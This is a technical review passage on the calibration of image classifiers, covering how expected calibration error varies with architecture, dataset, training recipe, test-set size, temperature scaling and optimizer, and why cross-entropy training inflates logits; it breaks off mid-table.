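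These differences do not depend on the choice of 15 bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) tested a ResNet-32, a VGG-16 and a MobileNetV2 from Yaofo Chen's collection, which also supplied the CIFAR-100 networks in the table, and found that ECE stayed nearly the same as the number of bins changed.

### VGG-16 from one dataset to another

The calibration ranking of these families changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, all four VGG networks have a lower ECE than any of the ResNets, and MobileNetV2 has the highest. On CIFAR-100, VGG-16 and VGG-19 are the worst calibrated of the 15 networks, and MobileNetV2 is better calibrated than every VGG. Vasilev and D'yakonov also tested four networks on ImageNet, where VGG-19 again has a lower ECE (3.69%) than a MobileNetV2 (6.85%).

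The networks for each dataset came from a different collection with its own way of training, so the datasets may not explain all of these differences. A better test keeps the architecture and most of the training settings fixed. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and the same learning rate and weight decay, although the number of training epochs could differ. ECE was 4.48% on CIFAR-10 and 22.37% on CIFAR-100, five times as high.

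Much of the increase in VGG-16's ECE from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 follows from its higher error rate. Other scores in the thesis imply that the network misclassified about 9% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 33% of the CIFAR-100 ones. The ratio of ECE to error therefore rises only from about 0.5 to about 0.7. This ratio would be 1 if the network were certain of every prediction, so VGG-16 was somewhat closer to complete certainty on CIFAR-100.

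Corbière's accuracy figures help explain the size of the error. On CIFAR-100, his VGG-16 correctly classified 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones. If the network was overconfident at every level, an ECE of 22.37% puts its average confidence on test images close to 90%. That would be about right for the training images but is far too high for new ones.

A harder dataset doesn't always mean a higher ECE. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and on Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. Its accuracy was 68.11% on CIFAR-100 and 44.70% on Food101, but its ECE was 0.20 on both. Lower accuracy allows more overconfidence, so the ECE on Food101 could have been much higher. ResNet-50 was both more accurate and better calibrated than VGG-16 on Food101, with an accuracy of 81.73% and an ECE of 0.08.

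The published figures for VGG-16 also vary between studies. On CIFAR-10, Corbière's 4.48% is more than twice the 1.86% of Vasilev and D'yakonov. On CIFAR-100, Scafarto et al. took their network from the same collection as Vasilev and D'yakonov but measured an accuracy about five points lower. They used only 2,500 test images, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the image preparation or the version of the weights probably differed. The two ECEs were still close, at 20.03% and 19.33%, even though Scafarto et al. used an estimator without bins.

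### The training recipe can outweigh the architecture

The networks in the CIFAR tables differ in more than their layers. Whoever trained them also chose a learning rate, a weight decay, a number of epochs and a way of altering the training images, and any of these can affect calibration. Vasilev and D'yakonov's data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, because two architectures appear twice on CIFAR-10, once from each of two collections:

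| Architecture | Collection | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Phan | 93.44 | 2.50 |
| ResNet-50 | Mukhoti and Kulharia | 95.02 | 4.26 |
| DenseNet-121 | Phan | 93.92 | 1.86 |
| DenseNet-121 | Mukhoti and Kulharia | 94.92 | 4.53 |

In both cases where the architecture is the same, the more accurate version has the worse ECE. The DenseNet-121 versions from different sources differ by 2.67 percentage points, which is more than the 1.51-point range across the 13 architectures from Phan's collection (from 1.41% for VGG-13 to 2.92% for MobileNetV2).

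Changing only the loss function can have an even larger effect. Mukhoti and colleagues trained some of their networks with focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to images whose true class already has a high predicted probability. In Vasilev and D'yakonov's measurements on CIFAR-100, the strongest setting reduced the ECE of DenseNet-121 from 20.90% to 4.49% and raised its accuracy from 75.32% to 76.10%. This 16.41-point drop in ECE is larger than the gap between the best and worst calibrated of the 15 CIFAR-100 networks in the first table.

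How a network is trained can even affect whether it is overconfident or underconfident. EfficientNet-B8 was the most accurate of the four ImageNet networks in the study, at 85.52%, but it also had the highest ECE, at 8.98%. Unlike most of the others, it was underconfident. Vasilev and D'yakonov suspect the cause was label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 1 for the true class.

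Galil and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet networks with the same architecture and training, apart from one change. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved ECE more than pretraining on a larger dataset or training on deliberately distorted images did. They also found that Vision Transformers from several training regimes were better calibrated than any other networks in the collection, but those from other regimes were not unusually well calibrated. Neither the amount of training data nor the alterations made to the images explained the difference.

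The same objection applies to the VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 pair on CIFAR-100. Both networks come from the same collection, so they were probably trained with similar recipes, which makes a real architectural difference more plausible. But a learning rate or weight decay that suits one network may not suit the other. Training many designs with one fixed recipe removes some of this ambiguity, and training each design several times would show how much of a gap is due to chance. A downloaded network usually comes from a single run with one random starting point (the seed), so its users can't tell how much the ECE would vary between runs.

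### How much a small test set can decide

With 5,000 test images, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and ECE has a similar uncertainty when a network is overconfident at every confidence level. The eight-point ECE gap between VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be sampling noise, but the 0.27-point gap between ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 could easily be noise.

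On CIFAR-10 the problem is worse because the ECEs are so small. Even a perfectly calibrated network would not score zero on a finite test set, since the accuracy in each bin would differ slightly from the confidence by chance, and ECE counts differences in both directions. If such a network put 4,500 of 5,000 images into the top bin and spread the rest over ten lower ones, its expected ECE would be about 0.6%, a large part of the 1.41% measured for VGG-13.

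*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) reached a more sceptical conclusion about an earlier release of Phan's CIFAR-10 networks, which included VGG, ResNet and MobileNet. Different estimators of calibration error, even two estimators of ECE, ranked the networks in different orders. The paper calls it "completely unclear" whether the estimates show that the networks are miscalibrated at all. That doubt seems reasonable for the CIFAR-10 rankings, but it hardly applies to gaps of 10 or 20 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

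Medical datasets are often much smaller. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* (Nayak and Panicker, 2026) compared VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet on breast images. The pretrained networks were well calibrated on microscope images of tissue, but some networks did worse on BUSI, a set of 780 ultrasound images. If a fifth of BUSI were used for testing, the test set would have 156 images, and an accuracy of 92% would have a standard error of more than two percentage points. Differences of a few points in ECE between architectures would then be very weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.

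How researchers split the images into training and test data can matter more than which network they choose. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) evaluated four architectures on brain scans using two kinds of split. The patient-disjoint split kept all of a patient's images together, in either the training or the test data. The image-level split allowed a patient's images to appear in both, so a network could be tested on slices very similar to ones it had trained on.

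| Architecture | ECE, patient-disjoint | ECE, image-level |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0228 | 0.0040 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0320 | 0.0076 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0321 | 0.0034 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0383 | 0.0093 |

The image-level split made every network look four to nine times better calibrated. It also moved ResNet-50 from third place to first, while MobileNetV2 came last under both splits. ResNet-50's ECE fell by 0.0287 (95% confidence interval 0.0134 to 0.0456), more than the 0.0155 gap between the best and worst architectures under the stricter split. A hospital that trusted the image-level figures would expect almost perfect confidence scores and then find them much less reliable on new patients.

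### What is known about Xception

Medical studies often include Xception but tend to evaluate only its predicted labels. *Incorporating a Novel Dual Transfer Learning Approach for Medical Images* compares models from all four families (VGG-16, Xception, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2) on skin-cancer images. It evaluates them by accuracy, precision, recall, specificity and F1-score, none of which reflects the models' confidence.

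*Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* also reports test loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities. Xception had a test accuracy of 95.69% and a test loss of 0.195, compared with 91.81% and 0.283 for VGG-16. The lower loss doesn't show that Xception was better calibrated, since it could come entirely from better separation of the classes.

The training figures give some reason to suspect that Xception was more prone to overconfidence than VGG-16. Carrell and colleagues argue that overconfidence comes from the gap between training and test performance, and Xception's gap was larger. It classified every training image correctly, and its training loss was 0.067, about a third of its test loss. VGG-16 had nearly the same loss on both sets, 0.282 and 0.283. However, a model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate, so Xception's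 was at most 4.31 percentage points on the test set, against 8.19 for VGG-16.

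## Thousands of small networks trained alike: does architecture itself decide calibration?

Downloaded copies of VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 differ in architecture and often in training, so either could cause a gap in ECE between them. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this problem by measuring 117,702 small convolutional networks from a public collection, all trained with standard settings. Architecture does affect ECE in these networks, but a design that is well calibrated on one dataset is often poorly calibrated on another.

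### What the collection contains

Neural architecture search algorithms automatically look for good network designs within a search space, a fixed list of permitted designs. Training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have trained all the designs in a space once and published the results for others to look up. Tao and colleagues used one such collection, NATS-Bench, which Dong and colleagues released in 2021.

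Each network in NATS-Bench is a chain of small blocks, or cells, in a fixed overall layout. One part of the collection, the topology space, varies the wiring inside the cell. A cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations:

- a 3 × 3 convolution
- a 1 × 1 convolution
- 3 × 3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged
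- zero, which removes the edge

Choosing one of five operations for each of six edges gives 15,625 cells, but the skip and zero operations make many of them equivalent, leaving 6,466 different ones. These cells first appeared in 2020 as NAS-Bench-201. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), NAS-Bench-201 also records loss and accuracy after every training epoch.

The other part, the size space, uses only the cell that did best on CIFAR-100 and varies the number of channels at five places in the network. Each place has eight options, from 8 to 64 channels, which gives 32,768 designs.

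NATS-Bench trained every design separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Training lasted 200 epochs in the topology space and 90 in the size space. The total of 117,702 counts each of the 39,234 different designs three times, once per dataset.

Tao and colleagues computed 102 measurements. Ninety come from five binned calibration errors, each computed with nine bin counts, before and after temperature scaling. The other twelve include cross-entropy, the Brier score and calibration errors that don't use bins. ECE ranked the networks in nearly the same order as most of the alternatives.

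Any two topology networks for CIFAR-100 were trained on the same images for the same number of epochs, so a difference in their ECEs must come from the cell, the random starting point or chance in the test sample. The collection also includes many poor designs that would normally go unpublished, so it shows how calibration behaves outside the successful families. However, all the designs were trained with one recipe, and some might do better with another.

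### Calibration on one dataset says little about another

To compare datasets, Tao and colleagues ranked the networks by ECE on each and calculated Kendall's rank correlation. This coefficient is the share of network pairs ranked in the same order on two datasets, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. For example, a coefficient of 0.22 means that 61% of pairs are in the same order on both datasets, and 0 means that half are.

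| Networks | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,466 topologies | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 most accurate topologies | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.30 |
| 100 most accurate topologies | 0.14 | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| All 32,768 size variants | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.57 |

Calibration rankings agree strongly only between the two harder datasets, and that agreement weakens sharply among the more accurate networks. Much of it probably comes from weak cells that behave similarly on both. Anyone choosing a network will look only at the accurate ones, and among the top 1,000, the two harder datasets rank 65% of pairs in the same order. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 the figure is only 39%, so the better calibrated of two accurate networks on CIFAR-10 is more often than not the worse calibrated on ImageNet16-120.

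CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a format and an origin but contain different images of different classes, so the low agreement between them is less surprising than Tao and colleagues suggest. They find it notable because, they write, the two datasets contain the same images.

Random variation also pulls the coefficients towards zero, making them look weaker than the true relationships. The total of 117,702 trained networks works out to one per design and dataset, and another run of the same design could give a different result. *Learning to Rank Ace Neural Architectures via Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain* (2021) allows for this by drawing one of three recorded trials at random for each architecture, so an architecture's accuracy can differ between experiments. The limited number of test images adds more noise. Tao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR test set for temperature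 scaling, which left 8,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The true agreement between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among the best networks is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.13, but this kind of noise would not produce a coefficient of −0.22 from 1,000 networks.

### Accuracy and ECE among the best networks and among all

On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found that higher accuracy went with lower ECE among networks that were more than 90% accurate, whose ECEs ranged from about 4% to 6.5%. The pattern disappears across the whole topology space, where ECE ranges from near zero to about 12%. They conclude that accuracy and calibration improve together only among good networks, which counts against a general trade-off between the two.

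Differences in error rate can account for most of the pattern among the good networks. A network with 94.01% accuracy and an ECE of 4.25% has an ECE 0.71 times its error rate. For a network with 90% accuracy and an ECE of 6.5%, the ratio is 0.65. The more accurate network has a lower ECE because it makes fewer mistakes, but its confidence is no more realistic relative to its error rate. Its ratio of 0.71 is close to the 0.74 that Guo and colleagues' figures give for ResNet-110 on the same dataset.

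The appendix complicates the conclusion. For CIFAR-10, the Kendall coefficient between accuracy and ECE is 0.49 for the 1,000 most accurate networks, 0.05 for the top 5,000 and −0.04 for all of them. Read literally, 0.49 would mean that more accurate networks tended to have *higher* ECE, the opposite of what the text says. The calculation may have ranked networks so that a low ECE counts as a high score. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, the coefficients for all topologies are 0.53 and 0.65, so accuracy and ECE are related across the whole space, not only among the best designs. The direction of that relationship is uncertain because the sign is in doubt.

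On CIFAR-10, the relationship between ECE and robustness, meaning accuracy on images altered by noise, frost or blur, also depends on which networks are included. It is strong among the 1,000 most accurate networks, but for most types of alteration it fades once weaker networks are added. Robustness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring calibration directly.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether a search algorithm could find better calibrated designs. A search for the lowest ECE alone might return an inaccurate network, so they combined the two goals in a harmonic calibration score:

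$$\text{HCS}_\beta = (1+\beta)\,\frac{\text{Acc}\,(1-\text{ECE})}{\beta\,\text{Acc} + (1-\text{ECE})}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to calibration. The table compares searches for accuracy alone with searches that used $\beta = 3$, all on CIFAR-10.

| Algorithm | Accuracy (%), accuracy search | ECE (%), accuracy search | Accuracy (%), HCS search | ECE (%), HCS search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
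| Regularized evolution | 93.91 | 4.20 | 93.62 | 3.90 |
| Local search | 94.01 | 4.25 | 93.57 | 3.91 |
| Random search | 93.52 | 4.15 | 93.55 | 4.23 |

Two of the algorithms lowered ECE by about 0.3 percentage points but reduced accuracy by a similar amount, while random search brought no improvement. This is a tiny improvement for a search through thousands of designs. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, lowered the ECE of Wang and colleagues' 32-layer ResNet by far more on the same dataset.

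### Width, kernels and operations

The size space gives the clearest evidence about a single design choice, because only the number of channels changes while the cell and the recipe stay fixed. As networks grow, ECE on CIFAR-10 rises among the smallest sizes and then falls, but on ImageNet16-120 it keeps rising. When Tao and colleagues increased the channel count in all five places together from 8 to 64, ECE on ImageNet16-120 rose from about 3% to 8%, while width made only a modest difference on CIFAR-10.

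Carrell and colleagues argue that overconfidence comes from the gap between training and test performance, which is a plausible explanation. A very narrow network cannot fit its training images, so it should show little overconfidence. Adding width first lets it fit them, which widens the gap. Once it fits nearly all of them, more width mainly improves test accuracy, which narrows the gap again. The networks may reach that stage on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet16-120.

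Tao and colleagues suggest that survivorship bias may explain the earlier finding that larger networks are worse calibrated, since the literature mostly ignores designs that perform badly. This seems unconvincing for the 2017 experiments, in which Guo and colleagues varied depth and width within one family of networks. The rise on ImageNet16-120 also agrees with Guo's results. The better objection is that the effect of width depends on the dataset. There was already some evidence of this on CIFAR-100, where wider MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 models had lower ECE.

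It is also doubtful how far the ImageNet16-120 result applies to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The dataset's 16 × 16 images have about 1/200 as many pixels as the 224 × 224 images that such classifiers commonly use. Even the widest networks classify fewer than half the test images correctly, compared with nearly 78% for the ResNet-152 of 2017 on full ImageNet. An ECE of 8% is less than a sixth of their error rate, so these networks are still far from fully confident in every prediction. The effect of depth remains untested because all the networks share the same overall layout.

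Evidence on kernels, the small grids of weights that make up filters, is weaker. Cells with more kernel weights did not have systematically higher ECE, so having fewer parameters did not guarantee better calibration. ECE did vary less between designs among the cells with more kernel weights.

Tao and colleagues examined the operations in the 20 topologies with the highest harmonic score on CIFAR-10. These cells tended to have convolutions on the first, fifth and sixth edges, and all 20 had a skip connection on the fourth. In the benchmark's usual numbering, the fourth edge joins the cell's input directly to its output, so these cells resemble ResNet blocks.

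With $\beta = 1$, the score gives accuracy and calibration about equal weight, but accuracy varies far more across the space. The top 20 may therefore simply be accurate networks, so they don't establish which design choices improve calibration. The same data allow a better test. Each of the 15,625 cells has 24 neighbours that differ from it on exactly one edge, and comparing each cell with its neighbours would show how ECE changes when one operation replaces another.

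### Temperature scaling does not preserve the ranking

The networks with the best raw ECE do not stay near the top after recalibration, as they should if raw ECE measured a lasting quality of a design. For the topology networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation coefficient between 15-bin ECE before and after temperature scaling is 0.05 in the main text of Tao and colleagues and −0.01 in their appendix. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.00. They report similar results for ImageNet16-120, but the appendix prints the same table of coefficients for it as for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet16-120 figures appear to be a copying error.

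We would expect a coefficient near zero if raw ECE mostly reflects inflated logits, which the fitted temperature corrects. Chance also matters more after scaling, because the remaining ECEs are small. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient between the 15-bin and 100-bin rankings falls from 0.94 before scaling to 0.45 afterwards. Someone who plans to recalibrate therefore has little reason to choose an architecture for its raw ECE, and would do better to compare the candidates after scaling.

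### Checks on transformers and pretrained models

The appendix repeats some of these tests on networks that people are more likely to use. One group consists of six hand-designed convolutional networks: four ResNets, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet. Another has 11 vision transformers that were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 60 more epochs on each dataset. A third has seven versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify the images in a dataset without training on that dataset, by matching each image to the class names.

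| Networks | Number | ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ECE on CIFAR-100 before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology space | 6,466 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Hand-designed, cross-entropy | 6 | 0.60 | −0.73 |
| Vision transformers | 11 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| CLIP without further training | 7 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

In all three groups, more than three quarters of the pairs of networks rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that calibration does carry over between these two datasets. Tao and colleagues instead treat the results as confirmation that it doesn't carry over between datasets. The samples are small, and with six networks a coefficient at least as far from zero as 0.6 would occur by chance about one time in seven, but 0.6 is still hard to call "minimal correlation", as they do. When they retrained the six hand-designed networks with other losses, the coefficient fell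 to 0.33 for focal loss and 0.47 for a loss with a built-in calibration penalty.

The transformer results support the original conclusion better on ImageNet16-120, where the models' ranking correlates with their rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at −0.38 and −0.27, respectively. But unlike the small convolutional networks, the transformers had already been trained on ImageNet, the source of the ImageNet16-120 images.

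Results for temperature scaling are also mixed. Scaling almost reverses the order of the hand-designed networks on CIFAR-100, with 13 of 15 pairs changing places. The CLIP models keep more of their original order. The only check that uses ImageNet at its normal scale covers seven models pretrained on about two billion captioned images and then trained further on ImageNet. The correlation coefficient between their ECEs before and after scaling is 0.14.

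## Why softmax training keeps raising confidence after the training errors are gone

Most of the CIFAR networks described so far were overconfident across architectures, and dividing their logits by a single number removed most of the calibration error. This suggests a shared cause, most likely the training loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, even after a network classifies every training image correctly.

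### The loss on one image

An image's margin, $m$, is the logit of its true class minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive if the network classifies the image correctly and negative if it doesn't. With two classes, softmax gives the true class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the cross-entropy on that image and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \ell'(m) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

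The slope is the negative of the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. Softmax never makes that probability exactly zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The gains shrink quickly, though, as the slope goes from −0.119 at a margin of 2 to −0.018 at 4 and −0.0003 at 8.

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower its loss just by scaling up its logits. All the margins are then positive, so doubling every logit doubles every margin and reduces the loss on every image without changing the predicted labels. This can be repeated indefinitely, so no finite set of logits minimizes the loss. If the network still gets some training images wrong, doubling the logits makes those margins more negative and raises the loss on those images. Training errors therefore limit how large the logits can usefully become.

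The same holds for $K$ classes, where the loss on an image lies between $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$. It does not hold for every loss. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini and colleagues also trained networks with squared error on the logits, using targets of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This loss reaches its minimum at those finite logits. With ten classes, softmax turns them into a confidence of only 0.23, and the networks were severely underconfident. Label smoothing also makes the best margin finite, because its target probability for the true class is slightly below 1.

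### The same growth on test images

An invented example shows how this affects new images. Suppose every training image has a margin of $+m$. On the test set, 90% of the images also have a margin of $+m$, but the other 10% have $-m$, so the network is confidently wrong about them. Since $\log(1+e^{m}) = m + \log(1+e^{-m})$, the average test loss is

$$0.9\,\ell(m) + 0.1\,\ell(-m) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m.$$

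If a two-class classifier gets every training image right and 10% of test images wrong, always with the same margin $m$ between its two logits, its average test loss is $\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1m$. The first term is the training loss, which shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. The second is the test error rate multiplied by the margin, which grows without limit. Their sum is lowest where $1/(1+e^{m}) = 0.1$, which gives $m = \log 9 \approx 2.20$ and a confidence of 0.90, equal to the test accuracy.

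| Margin size | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.018 | 0.082 |
| 6.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 0.002 | 0.098 |

Test accuracy is 90% in every row. As the margin grows from 2.20 to 6, the training loss falls almost to zero while the test loss nearly doubles.

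The two ECE columns move in opposite directions because the network is 100% accurate on the training images but only 90% accurate on the test images. On the training images, any confidence below 1 is underconfidence, and larger logits reduce it. Once the margin passes 2.20, the same increase in confidence moves it further above the test accuracy. The two ECEs then always add up to 0.10, the test error rate, so any decrease in training ECE raises test ECE by the same amount.

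Dividing the logits by 6/2.20, or about 2.7, would perfectly calibrate the network in the last row. That temperature is close to the 1.8 to 2.5 that Wang, Feng and Zhang fitted to their 32-layer ResNet. Real networks have a wide range of margins, so one temperature can't calibrate them perfectly.

### How fast the logits grow

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out the rate of this growth for linear classifiers, which compute their logits as weighted sums of the inputs. They assumed that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data, the weights keep growing roughly in proportion to $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and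 the training loss falls roughly as $1/t$.

At large margins $m$, the slope of the loss is close to $e^{-m}$ in size, so each step increases the margin by an amount proportional to $e^{-m}$. As a result, $e^{m}$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, and $m$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 200 steps therefore adds about as much margin as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

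Although the weights keep growing, their direction converges. It approaches the direction that makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. A linear classifier's labels depend only on the direction of its weights, so they settle down while confidence keeps rising. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the limiting classifier gets even one validation image wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as a multiple of $\log t$. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay:

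| Epoch | Weight norm | Training error (%) | Training loss | Validation error (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 10.4 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 11.1 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 9.1 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0 | 0.0001 | 8.92 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0 | 0.00003 | 8.9 | 1.18 |

The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, rises by an average of 2.2 for each doubling of training time. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, the validation error hardly changes, but the validation loss rises by half. If nearly all of the final validation loss comes from the 8.9% of images the network gets wrong, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the true class.

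Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend watching the validation error instead. This is good advice for someone who needs only the labels, but for a clinic that relies on the probabilities, the model is much worse at epoch 4,000 than at epoch 50, at least until someone recalibrates it. The same explanation fits the 2017 training curve of Guo and colleagues, in which cross-entropy rose while the error was still falling.

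The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. Most training runs also end after a few hundred epochs and use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Eventually the penalty outweighs the small remaining gain from larger margins, and the weights stop growing. This may be why Guo and colleagues found that ECE kept improving as they increased weight decay beyond the setting with the lowest classification error.

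### Why test images do not get the same margins

Growing logits do harm because some test margins are negative even when every training margin is positive. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) describes how training and test margins differ when a classifier has many input features relative to the number of training examples. The theory uses two classes whose examples form overlapping bell-shaped clouds. On new examples, the logits of each class also follow a bell curve, and the classifier gets the examples in the overlapping tails wrong. On the training examples, the curve has the same shape, except that every example that would have fallen in the tail sits exactly at the smallest margin, on the correct side of the boundary.

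If a new example's margin is distributed as $Z$, a training example's margin is distributed as $\max(\kappa, Z)$, where $\kappa > 0$ is the smallest training margin. The classifier raises to $\kappa$ any training margin that would otherwise be smaller, by using accidental features of the training examples that new examples do not share.

Lyu and colleagues again found training margins that looked like a bell curve with one tail pushed to the boundary, this time in real image data. They passed CIFAR-10 images through a trained ResNet-18 and used the 512 numbers its earlier layers produce for each image as inputs to a new final layer, which they trained on 555 images to separate two classes, such as dogs and deer. In their theory, calibration error falls as the number of training examples rises relative to the number of inputs, because the classifier is then less able to push that tail to the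 boundary.

This gap grows gradually during training. The small Vision Transformer that Carrell and colleagues tracked was well calibrated after 608 batches. After 992 batches, its test error was still falling, but most of its predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more and it was becoming overconfident. Stopping training at the first sign of overconfidence would therefore have meant somewhat lower accuracy.

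They also trained eight networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Final test ECE rose roughly linearly with final test error, as the equal-margin example predicts for networks whose confidence approaches 100% on every image.

### A bound on ECE from the margins

Morosini and colleagues turned the link between margins and calibration into an inequality. For any network and any set of images,

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr],$$

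where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images. An image with a large positive margin adds almost nothing to the right-hand side, and an image with a negative margin adds more than $K-1$ before averaging.

The proof has three steps. First, the gap between accuracy and confidence in a bin can't be larger than the average gap on its images, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Second, the gap on a single image is at most $1-p_y$, the probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. The gap equals $1-p_y$ if the prediction is right, and if it is wrong, the gap is the confidence, which is part of $1-p_y$. Third, by the softmax formula, $1-p_y$ is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$.

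On training images that the network classifies correctly without exception, there is also a lower bound:

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr] \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr].$$

Once the training errors are gone, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so training ECE is the average gap between confidence and 1, however the bins are chosen. It must therefore shrink towards zero as the margins grow.

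The bound is much less informative for test images. Every misclassified image has $e^{-m}$ of at least 1, so a ten-class network with a 20% error rate has a bound of at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, although ECE can never exceed 1. For ten classes, the bound can be informative only if the error rate is below about 11%. Morosini and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. It is mainly useful for showing why good calibration on training images doesn't guarantee good calibration on test images, since larger logits shrink $e^{-m}$ on correctly classified images and increase it on misclassified ones.

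Morosini and colleagues saw training ECE start small, rise to a peak and then fall in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units trained on CIFAR-10. This complicates Carrell and colleagues' finding that training ECE is always close to zero. Both groups found it near zero at the end of training, when the networks have fitted their training images.

### What the optimizer changes

The choice of optimizer could also affect how large the margins become. Morosini and colleagues compared five optimizers on their small network. Plain gradient descent uses all the training images for each step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally. SAM searches for weights at which the loss stays low when they change slightly.

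Muon's combination of near-zero training ECE and high test ECE comes from this comparison. Morosini and colleagues attribute it to unusually large margins on the training images, and they call the resulting overconfidence on test images severe. However, a second experiment with a 20-layer ResNet does not single Muon out:

| Optimizer | Training ECE | Test accuracy (%) | Test ECE | Test ECE / error |
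|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 | 75.2 | 0.081 | 0.33 |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 80.7 | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| Muon | 0.003 | 80.3 | 0.065 | 0.33 |
| SAM | 0.006 | 85.0 | 0.020 | 0.13 |

With SGD, AdamW and Muon, test ECE is about a third of the error rate, and the three optimizers' ECEs differ by no more than the variation across each one's three runs. SAM has the highest accuracy and by far the lowest test ECE. The test results come from the training step that did best on validation images, so the table may not show overconfidence that developed later.

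Morosini and colleagues then added two penalties to cross-entropy, one on changes in the prediction when the image changes slightly and one on how steeply the margin varies with the pixels. They wanted the margins to hold for similar images as well as the training images. With the Muon optimizer, test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.7%. ECE fell by less with the other optimizers. With SGD and AdamW, focal loss reached a lower ECE than the new penalties did.

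A more direct test is to stop the optimizer from lowering the loss by scaling up the weights. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, removed the part of each layer's update that points along the layer's existing weights. In many networks, that part changes only the size of the logits. He trained ResNet-18 on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, with 20 random starting points for each method. He also trained a Wide ResNet, with five starting points for each method.

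| Network | Method | Accuracy (%) | Largest logit | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 75.18 | 13.58 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18 | Modified | 75.27 | 13.03 | 0.161 |
| Wide ResNet | SGD | 78.54 | 12.11 | 0.14 |
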